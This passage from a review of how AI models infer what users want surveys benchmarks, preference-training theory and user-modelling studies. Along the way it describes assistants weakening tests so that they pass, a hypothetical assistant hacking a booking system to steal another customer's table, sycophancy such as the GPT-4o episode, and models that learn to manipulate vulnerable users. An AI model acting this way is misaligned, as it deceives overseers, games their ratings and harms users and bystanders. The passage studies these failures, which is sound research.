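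Suppose a programmer thinks another team owns the code, so repairing it never occurs to them. They either edit the failing test or leave it failing. They would value a repair at 2, an edited test at 1 and a failing test at 0. At first, the assistant thinks it equally likely that they value an edited test at 2 and a repair at 1. With β = 1, each choice the programmer makes multiplies the odds of this mistaken hypothesis by the factor shown.

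| What the programmer does | Assistant assumes they considered a repair | Assistant knows they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the test | 2.72 | 1.20 |
| Leaves it failing | 1 | 0.44 |
| Edits eight tests and leaves three failing | about 2,980 | 0.39 |

After eleven failing tests, an assistant with the wrong set of options is more than 99.9% sure that the programmer prefers edited tests, and more data makes it more confident in this mistake. After the same tests, an assistant with the right set gives the correct option a 72% probability.

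Dragan recommends that systems stay uncertain about what people value instead of settling on one best guess, but she warns that this does not correct systematically biased feedback. In the example, the assistant started with even odds and followed Bayes' rule, yet still became almost certain of something false. It could have noticed a problem by checking its predictions, since under either hypothesis it expected the programmer to leave only about one test in eleven failing. This check is easy with an explicit model because the probabilities are written down.

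Some errors of this kind do no harm. Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across grids containing lava, and varied both the routes the person could choose and the routes the robot thought they could choose. The median loss was zero for every kind of error. When the person could take the best route, the robot tended to be overconfident if it assumed too few options and underconfident if it assumed too many. If these two errors are equally likely and don't change which route the person picks, their effects on performance cancel out on average.

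The worst losses came when the best route was not open to the person, and the person's real options and the options the robot assumed they had each included routes the other lacked. The person's choice could then be the worst of the routes the robot assumed were available, and the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. In another test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, all of which crossed lava. The robot thought they could have avoided the lava by never reaching the goal, so it misread their choice. Its conclusions were badly wrong but also less certain than they should have been, so low confidence does not guarantee that an error is harmless.

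### Applying a correct preference in the wrong situation

An assistant can also have a correct user model and misuse it. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested this with 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference and the same request, but the preference should be applied in only one. In one pair, the user will drink only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to buy at a market stall. The user has enough credit for that coffee in one situation, but only enough for coffee from the self-serve urn in the other.

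The models received the preference in a list of 16 memories, with instructions to use memories when relevant. In one test they chose one of four replies, and in the other they wrote their own. A pair counts as a success only if the model handles both situations properly. All figures are percentages of pairs.

| Model | Choosing a reply: success | Writing a reply: success | Writing a reply: preference used in both situations |
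|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4 | 9.3 | 88.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5 | 10.6 | 83.6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4 | 5.7 | 90.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9 | 17.9 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9 | 18.3 | 75.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2 | 13.5 | 81.3 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1 | 12.7 | 81.2 |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6 | 3.6 | 92.0 |

The two tests have different scoring rules, so their success rates are not directly comparable. But even on pairs where a model chose the right reply both times, it used the preference in both of its own replies only 72–92% of the time. Claude Opus 5 chose the reply recommending the urn coffee when it saw the options, but in its own answer it told the user to skip the urn and find another shop later.

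This looks like the reverse of the failure in which agents ignored arrangements their users had agreed to. The stored preference was readable and correct, but the models relied on it too much. Without the memories, their answers seldom matched the preference in either situation. Filtering memories for relevance would not solve the problem, since a coffee preference, for example, is relevant to a coffee order whether or not the user can afford that coffee. One such filter marked the preference as relevant in both situations for 98.6% of pairs.

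A stricter prompt, which told the models that a true preference might not apply, helped somewhat. GPT-6 Astra's success rate at writing replies rose from 17.9% to 26.8%, and it used the preference in both situations 54% of the time, down from 71%. The five models tested with this prompt still did so between 54% and 85.5% of the time.

The low success rates partly reflect strict scoring. Another language model judged the written replies and counted even implicit reliance on the preference as using it. Lu and colleagues left out pairs in which a reply covered both possibilities, such as one dish if the user is alone and another if they have company, though real users might be happy with such a reply. The situations were also synthetic, so the rates do not measure how often these failures happen in ordinary use.

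A coding assistant might store the preference "likes small edits". That is a good reason to keep a repair short, but not to change one line of a correct test instead of writing the thirty new lines the code needs.

### When ratings reward pleasing the user

Preference training has a different weakness, because raters can sincerely approve of a result that the assistant got by doing something they did not ask for. Dragan gives the example of someone who asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant hacks the booking system to replace another customer's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up, though they would object if they knew how the assistant got it. The assistant could also earn a thumbs-up by persuading the user to want a different restaurant.

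People can also approve of something they would rather not want. Dragan describes a user with an addiction who would like to quit but gives better ratings to replies that encourage it. In the failing-test example, a programmer who sees only the passing result may approve of an assistant that weakened the test.

Training can turn a slight bias in the ratings into a strong habit. Suppose raters prefer a flattering reply to an equally accurate plain one 55% of the time. If β = 0.1 and the starting policy gives each reply equally often, the trained policy will flatter the user about 88% of the time, by the same calculation used earlier for the 60–40 split.

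Something like this happened in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed its changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Offline evaluations and tests with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Several things changed at once, so the episode does not show how much the ratings contributed.

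Hired raters may not know what a particular user expects, which is a reason for developers to collect labels from the users themselves. But an assistant can flatter its users, and they often cannot see what it did to get the result.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Their paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, reports that even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with the others. This manipulation would barely change an average over all users. Safety training and filtering by another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

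To treat those users differently, the network must have inferred something about them from its input. It had therefore formed an implicit user model and used it against their interests. A written profile could serve the same purpose if training rewarded approval, since "responds well to praise" is an accurate entry that would help an assistant win approval by praising the user. A written entry does have the advantage that someone inspecting the profile might find it.

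Stored information about a user may also increase flattery without any further training. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made GPT-4o's sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence of a broad increase. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested models with two weeks of conversations from 38 people. Excessive agreement tended to rise when the models had information about the user, most of all with memory profiles, though the effect varied between models. The models also echoed users' viewpoints more, but only when they could infer those viewpoints accurately, so a more accurate user model can make this kind of flattery more likely.

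### Accounting for what raters believe

One response is to keep learning from ratings but interpret them in light of what the rater believed. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) starts from an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand was sometimes only in front of the ball, but raters watching a video thought it had grasped the ball and approved. A developer who knew what the raters believed could count their approval in favour of grasping the ball rather than appearing to grasp it.

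They describe behaviour by its features, such as "repairs the code" and "weakens the test". What the behaviour is worth to the person, and the rating they give it, are

value = Σ (strength of the feature in what happened) × (worth of the feature)

rating = Σ (strength of the feature in what the rater believes happened) × (worth of the feature)

Suppose the assistant weakens a test, and the programmer sees only that the test passes. The programmer believes that the assistant repaired the code and gives a rating of +1. Ordinary preference training assigns the +1 to weakening the test, whereas a system that models the programmer's belief assigns it to repairing the code.

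The value of a weakened test is still unknown because the programmer has never rated anything they believed to be one, so any value fits the data, including a positive one. If the assistant shows the edit and the programmer gives it −1, that rating determines both values. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ratings determine the value of every possible behaviour if the raters' beliefs, taken together, cover all the combinations of features that can occur. In practice, an assistant has to show people some of its bad behaviour in a form they recognise.

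The theory assumes that the developer knows which features raters think about and what they believe in each case. This is a large assumption, and a normative one of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for. Expectation alignment also took the user's beliefs as known. Lang and Forré relax the requirement by proving that a different set of features is enough if a linear formula can translate it into the raters' features in a way that fits their beliefs. They suggest that a large language model's internal features might work, but they did not test this.

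Preference training can also go wrong when raters misjudge the assistant's abilities. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who assumes the car drives perfectly prefers the cliff road. If the trained car drives imperfectly, that preference may send it over the edge.

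Their preference model is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α [S(A) − S(B)])

S adds up, over the steps of a path, how much better each action is than what the agent would normally do, with later steps counting for less. α sets how consistently the rater's choices follow these scores. The rater judges S for the agent they imagine, which may be better or worse than the real one. Suppose a safe action earns 0 points, while a risky one leads to a further choice that wins or loses 10. The risky action is better only if the agent will then choose correctly more than half the time, so two raters with the same goal can disagree because one expects the agent to choose correctly more often than the other does.

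In a simplified setting, Dandekar and colleagues prove that if a rater's estimate of one action's long-term value is off by δ, the trained policy's value falls by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on later rewards. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 can lower it by up to 10. They also trained agents in a grid world with cliffs and found that raters with accurate beliefs did not always produce the best result. The agents acted at random a fixed share of the time. When that share was 50%, raters who knew this produced better agents than raters who assumed perfect control (average returns of −7.36 and −8.45). When it was 10%, the raters who assumed perfect control produced better agents (3.11 against 1.47).

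They also tested whether such beliefs affect real people. Before comparing pairs of driving videos, some participants watched a car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group watched neither. The final data covered 46 people in each group. Those who had watched the crash favoured cautious driving more than those who had watched good driving, but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third. The analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence.

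The study suggests that some ratings of a coding assistant may reflect what raters think it can do. Raters who expect it to fail at a repair might prefer a small edit to the test instead, and training on their ratings would then teach a capable assistant to avoid repairs. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about the system's known limits, or showing them its latest behaviour throughout training. This is simpler than inferring raters' beliefs from their choices, but its success depends on how well raters understand what they are told.

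### Helping without inferring the goal

An assistant might avoid some of these problems by not estimating the user's goal at all. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) trains a coding assistant to leave the important choices to the user. Empowerment measures how much a person's next action influences what happens later. The paper measures it as the mutual information between the next piece of text the programmer writes and the resulting program, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Routine code has low empowerment because it is predictable, so the assistant should write that part and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

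To create training examples, the method, called Empower, takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point and asks a language model how predictable the next stretch is. It keeps the longest continuation of i tokens for which

−log₂ P(next i tokens | program so far) < η

and trains the assistant to produce that continuation. A threshold η of 1 allows any continuation with a probability above one half. Nobody has to rate anything, so the assistant has nothing to gain from flattery.

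Eighteen people tried the Empower assistant on programming problems, along with an untrained version of the same model that could suggest up to 20 tokens at a time. Fourteen said they would enjoy using the Empower assistant more. It made fewer and shorter suggestions, and participants accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's. They also deleted less of the text they had accepted from it. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, but that difference was not statistically significant.

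These results show that programmers like an assistant that stops when it should, at least on competition-style problems. Neither assistant estimated the user's goal and then planned around it, so the results are not evidence that it is better to avoid inferring goals.

Empower also depends on a model of people, in its case a language model that estimates what a programmer would probably write. If 95% of programmers would continue in one way, Empower treats that continuation as routine, even for the other 5%. The probability threshold, set by η, determines how much the assistant leaves to the user. In their simulations, Ellis and colleagues set η to 0.32, which requires a probability of about 80%, so a training example would end before a 60–40 choice between repairing the code and editing the test. In the study with people, they set η to 4, which requires only about 6%. At that setting, an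 example can continue past the choice, and the assistant can learn to make it for the programmer.

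## Which approach has scaled, and why

An approach can scale by continuing to work as developers enlarge the model and its training data, by covering more kinds of users and tasks, or by being used in products that reach many people. End-to-end preference training has the stronger record on the first and third. Its record on the second is mixed, because an assistant that accepts any request may still answer as if everyone were the average user.

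| Approach | Size of model and data | Range of users and tasks | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end preference training | the largest commercial models | any request in words, though often learned from pooled ratings | ChatGPT and similar assistants |
| Written profiles | small and large language models can read them | carried over well to new topics, less clearly to new people | memory files and stored memories in current assistants |
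| Probabilities over goals, used for planning | small networks, up to a few billion parameters | one game or one kind of household at a time | research prototypes |

AssistanceZero showed in Minecraft that explicit inference can work even when the number of possible goals is huge, though only in one game with a simulator that could reveal the right answer. The first two rows also overlap, because an assistant trained on preferences may keep written memories too. Wide use shows that people find a product worth having, but the product may still often misjudge what they expect.

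### The argument for general methods

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) makes the best-known case for leaving such inferences to training. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but the amount available looks fixed over a typical research project, so researchers try to improve their systems by building in what people know about the problem. This helps at first, but the improvement stops, and methods that can use more computation, above all search and learning, eventually perform better.

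Deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, entrants that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that relied more on computation and less on built-in assumptions. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to build in. He lists simple ways of thinking about "multiple agents" among the things developers should leave out, which bears directly on user models.

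Dialogue systems have a similar history. Restaurant-booking programs used to keep a dialogue state, a form with slots for details such as cuisine, area and price. Designers wrote rules for filling the slots and choosing the next reply. Researchers replaced the rules with trained components, and later with single networks that could produce both the state and the reply. General-purpose assistants mostly work without a fixed form, but they still fill slots when another program requires them, such as the date, time and number of guests for a booking system.

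Sutton's argument counts most heavily against user models whose contents people wrote by hand, such as Grundy's stereotypes, and less against profiles that a network learns to write. AssistanceZero relies on search and learning, the two methods Sutton recommends, and its designers supplied little more than the decision to predict the goal separately.

His examples also have a reliable measure of success, which user modelling lacks. The rules of chess determine whether a program has won, so extra computation brings more of what its developers want. An assistant may learn from the rating of a programmer who never noticed the edited test, so extra computation makes it better at earning that rating. A record of wins also doesn't show whether people can find out what a program assumed, and being able to find that out is one of the main reasons for wanting an explicit user model.

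### Why data on thoughts are scarce

People produce preference data whenever they click a result or press a thumbs-up button, but researchers have to ask them for their thoughts. For *ThoughtTrace*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,058 people through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. After a tutorial and a quiz, each person used a chatbot for two tasks of their own choosing, with ten minutes for each. As they chatted, they noted their reasons for sending messages and their reactions to the replies. The chatbot, which ran on one of 20 language models, had no access to these notes.

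This produced 10,174 notes in 2,155 conversations, or fewer than ten notes per person. LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection without such notes, contains a million conversations.

The notes contain thoughts that the messages leave out. In one example, a user asks for help preparing for a trip, and the note shows that they are anxious because they have little experience of travelling abroad. The chatbot replies with a standard checklist. The user finds it generic and is annoyed that it overlooks the conference they are attending, but in their next message they only ask for a more structured breakdown. Jin and colleagues had a language model rate how fully messages covered the thoughts behind them, from 1 (no overlap) to 5 (complete coverage). The average was 3.22 for reasons and 2.00 for reactions to the previous reply. A developer who learns from follow-up messages therefore misses much of what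 users thought of the answer.

To test whether the notes improve training, Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite replies that had dissatisfied users. Users' follow-up messages guided the rewriting in one version, and their private reactions guided it in another. They then used DPO to train Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, to prefer the rewritten replies to the originals. The table shows style-adjusted win rates on Arena-Hard, a test of how well models follow instructions.

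| Training of Qwen3.5-4B | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No further training | 22.5 |
| Rewrites guided by messages, from the WildChat collection | 41.5 |
| Rewrites guided by messages, from ThoughtTrace | 43.6 |
| Rewrites guided by thoughts, from ThoughtTrace | 48.1 |

Ordinary messages account for 21.1 of the 25.6 points gained, and thoughts add the other 4.5. The thoughts revealed 1,000 unsatisfactory replies, compared with 450 for the messages, so part of their advantage may come from having more examples. Arena-Hard measures general quality, not how well a reply suits the person who asked. Still, the experiment is a good sign that records of what users thought can improve an assistant during training, even if the finished assistant has no separate user model.

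The notes also helped models when they were answering. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to predict each user's next message, and a language model scored the predictions for similarity to the real message. The average score rose from 21.6 out of 100 with the conversation alone to 30.6 with the user's notes. Because the models received the user's real thoughts, this gain indicates how much a correct user model might help. An assistant that had to guess the thoughts would gain less.

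Writing down one's thoughts may change them, as Jin and colleagues acknowledge, and people can report only what they are aware of. These labels are therefore imperfect as well as expensive.

### What a capable agent has to learn

A network trained end to end might form a model of its users without any such labels. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that agents of a certain kind must have learned how their environment works. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

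- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and the agent sees the current state.
- After action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other.
- The agent receives a goal, which is a sequence of up to n steps or a choice between such sequences, and always acts in the same way given the same goal and history.
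- For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

An observer who can set the agent's goals and watch its choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

In the proof, an observer offers the agent pairs of incompatible goals and sees which it pursues. Suppose a programmer in the agent's environment approves an edited test 30% of the time. The observer tells the agent to edit a test on 20 occasions and get either at most k approvals or more than k, and to signal its choice with its first action. An ideal agent attempts the likelier outcome, which is more than k approvals when k is 5 or less, and at most k when k is 6 or more. The switch at 6 out of 20 gives the correct estimate of 0.3.

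With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.22 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101 steps, so agents that can carry out longer plans must have learned more accurate models. Rare events are an exception. If the programmer objects to something only 1% of the time, the bound at 101 steps is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent could treat an objection as impossible.

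Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent can choose the best action for every immediate goal without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities. An assistant trained on ratings of single replies is closer to this case than one trained on the outcomes of whole conversations.

If users are part of the environment, an assistant that reliably achieves long-term goals involving them must have learned how they respond to its actions. This favours the end-to-end approach, because nobody has to design that knowledge. Richens and colleagues instead conclude that, since learning a model is unavoidable, there is less reason to avoid building one explicitly, which also helps with planning and interpretability.

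The theorem takes the agent's goal as given, so it does not show that an assistant has inferred what its user wants. An assistant's main difficulty is that it does not know the user's goal. One could treat the goal as a hidden part of the state, but Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes this assumption and also allows agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half.

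Even so, the extended theorem defines success by the real state of the world, and an agent can succeed without knowing that it has. Cifuentes points out that if goals refer only to what the agent observes, an agent can be optimal without knowing the state of the world. A thumbs-up is an observation, and an assistant has to predict which replies people approve of to earn one. It may do this without representing whether those people think the test is right.

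The other assumptions also fit real users poorly. Users learn and lose patience, so their responses change over time, and if a user gives up on the assistant for good, some states can no longer be reached.

The recovered model would also be hard to read. It is a list of probabilities, which an observer obtains by setting the agent many artificial goals. Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals. An environment of this size has 2,000 probabilities (20 × 5 × 20), many of them zero in this case, and a conversation has vastly more states. The list would also describe how a programmer responds without stating the goals or beliefs behind the response. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the agent's policy contains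 the information, not how the agent uses it.

### Whether general training has been enough

So far, general training has not made language models reliable at inferring what users think and want. Each result below applies to models from a particular time, and the first covers the oldest models.

*Are explicit belief representations necessary?* (Pan and Bergen, 2025) compared GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o with a Bayesian model that represents beliefs explicitly. Suppose Paul asks, "Does John know that Julian dances salsa?" Listeners tend to conclude that Paul thinks Julian dances salsa, and more so if they have heard that Julian is Cuban than if they have heard he is German. The Bayesian model infers what Paul probably believes by calculating which question he would have chosen under each belief. The language models rated Paul's certainty from 0 to 1, as people had done in an earlier experiment.

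The Bayesian model's ratings fit people's ratings best. It scored 222 on the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, against 309 for GPT-4, 342 for GPT-4o and 380 for GPT-3.5-turbo. Adding the Bayesian model's predictions to any language model's improved the fit, but adding a language model's predictions to the Bayesian model's did not.

The comparison covers only the verbs "know" and "think", because the Bayesian model considers just five possible questions. On "know" alone, GPT-4 was closest to people. The researchers had also set three of the Bayesian model's parameters using people's ratings, but they did not adjust the language models this way. The result supports the conclusion that a hand-built model tuned to one kind of inference can beat general models from 2023 and 2024. This is narrower than Pan and Bergen's suggestion that explicit representations of belief might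 be necessary for human-like inferences of this kind. The comparison is also a small example of the scaling problem, since the language models could rate sentences with all 20 verbs in the original experiment.

*PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 models, including Claude 3 Opus, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It took questions from ten existing benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and medicine, and gave simulated users different preferences about how the answer should be explained. Each model answered in three ways: without any information about the user, after asking the user questions for up to five turns, and with the user's true preferences. A score of 0 means that asking questions did not improve on the answer given without user information, and 100 means that it worked as well as knowing the true preferences.

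In 61 of the 210 combinations of model and benchmark (29.0%), the average score was negative, which means that trying to personalise answers made them fit the user worse on average. This figure counts averages for whole combinations, although the paper sometimes describes it as 29.0% of attempts. The highest score in any combination was 40.3. Models asked fewer than 1.5 questions on average, and those that asked more tended to do better.

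Personalisation also reduced correctness, from 65.2% for generic answers to 60.1% after asking. Most of the drop remained when the models received the true preferences (61.8%), so part of it may come from preferences that make a problem harder to solve, such as wanting an explanation that avoids calculus.

GPT-4.1 may have lacked knowledge of what users commonly want. Across the ten benchmarks, it averaged about −6 when it asked its own questions. In the PEP experiment, the same model received the population's average preferences, asked nothing, and scored 75.5 on a similar scale. The comparison is rough because the two experiments differed in their tasks and users.

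*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) tests newer, moderately sized language models on planning puzzles, such as stacking blocks. A simulated person has false beliefs about the starting position and tells a robot only some of their goals. The model is given the true starting position, the one the person imagines, the stated goals and the plan the person expects, and must list all the person's goals. None of the models asked a question on its own initiative, though the prompt asked for an immediate answer. In a second test, the models first wrote questions, which another language model answered on the person's behalf. The table shows the percentage of puzzles in which a model listed every goal and no others.

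| Puzzle | Gemma 4 26B, no questions | Gemma 4 26B, after asking | Qwen3.5 27B, no questions | Qwen3.5 27B, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13 | 42 | 19 | 27 |
| Childsnack | 20 | 18 | 24 | 13 |
| Driverlog | 31 | 32 | 39 | 31 |
| Rovers | 22 | 21 | 52 | 37 |
| Satellite | 4 | 8 | 12 | 11 |

Asking questions helped Gemma greatly with one puzzle but made Qwen worse at four of the five, partly because of the answers it received. The model playing the person knew the true goals and sometimes listed them outright, but it also made false statements. On Rovers, the share of Qwen's lists that included a goal the person did not have rose from 5% to 34%.

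Low scores are partly unavoidable when the system asks no questions, because a plan has many effects and the person may have wanted only some of them. Sikes and Sreedharan have not yet tested the leading commercial models, so their results are only weak evidence of how those models would perform.

ThoughtTrace tested whether leading models from early 2026 (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) could infer what users had written in their private notes. A language model scored the guesses from 1 to 5, where 2 means minimal overlap and 3 partial overlap. The models averaged 2.93 for reasons and 2.54 for reactions. People guessing from the same conversations might not do much better, since some thoughts don't show in the text. But models also have trouble applying preferences they don't have to infer. In the PairPref tests, the still newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were given the preference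 in writing and often applied it where it did not belong.

Of these experiments, only Pan and Bergen's included a system with an explicit user model. The experiments show that general training leaves much to improve, but not whether an explicit model would do better over the same range of users and tasks.

### What explicit models cost at scale

Someone has to decide what an explicit model should keep track of, and people disagree about this even for a single request. Li and colleagues had three annotators judge which of 20 attributes, such as the amount of jargon, mattered in each of 20 scenarios. The annotators' agreement was 0.46, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The right value for an attribute also depends on the situation. In one of the paper's examples, the same person wants technical terms when studying for a medical exam and plain language in a medical emergency. A written profile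 avoids fixed categories, but whoever writes it still has to judge what is worth recording.

The number of possible users grows quickly with the number of attributes. The Bayesian Assistant for flight bookings could check all 624 of its possible users, but with ten features instead of four there would be almost 10 million, and with twenty about 95 trillion. The number of possible goals grows even faster when goals combine several steps. With ten possible steps there are 1,000 sequences of three, and about 10³⁰¹ ways to choose which of them count as success.

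Designers can avoid listing every possibility, but each shortcut has a drawback, as AssistanceZero's block-by-block predictions did. MindZero evaluates only a few hypotheses at a time, which may not include the right one. PEP's linear model takes little computation to update but can represent only simple links between preferences.

Records also go out of date. If there is a 5% chance each day that a programmer changes their mind about the specification, a note of what they think has about a 49% chance of still being right after two weeks (0.95¹⁴). Goals can change within a single conversation too. In ThoughtTrace, 12.5% of users' messages made a completely new request and 57% extended or built on an earlier one. Updating a user model after every message takes extra work, and each update may record something the user did not mean. An assistant without a separate record avoids that work, but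 old messages in a long conversation can still mislead it, and what it learned about people in general stays fixed until its developers retrain it.
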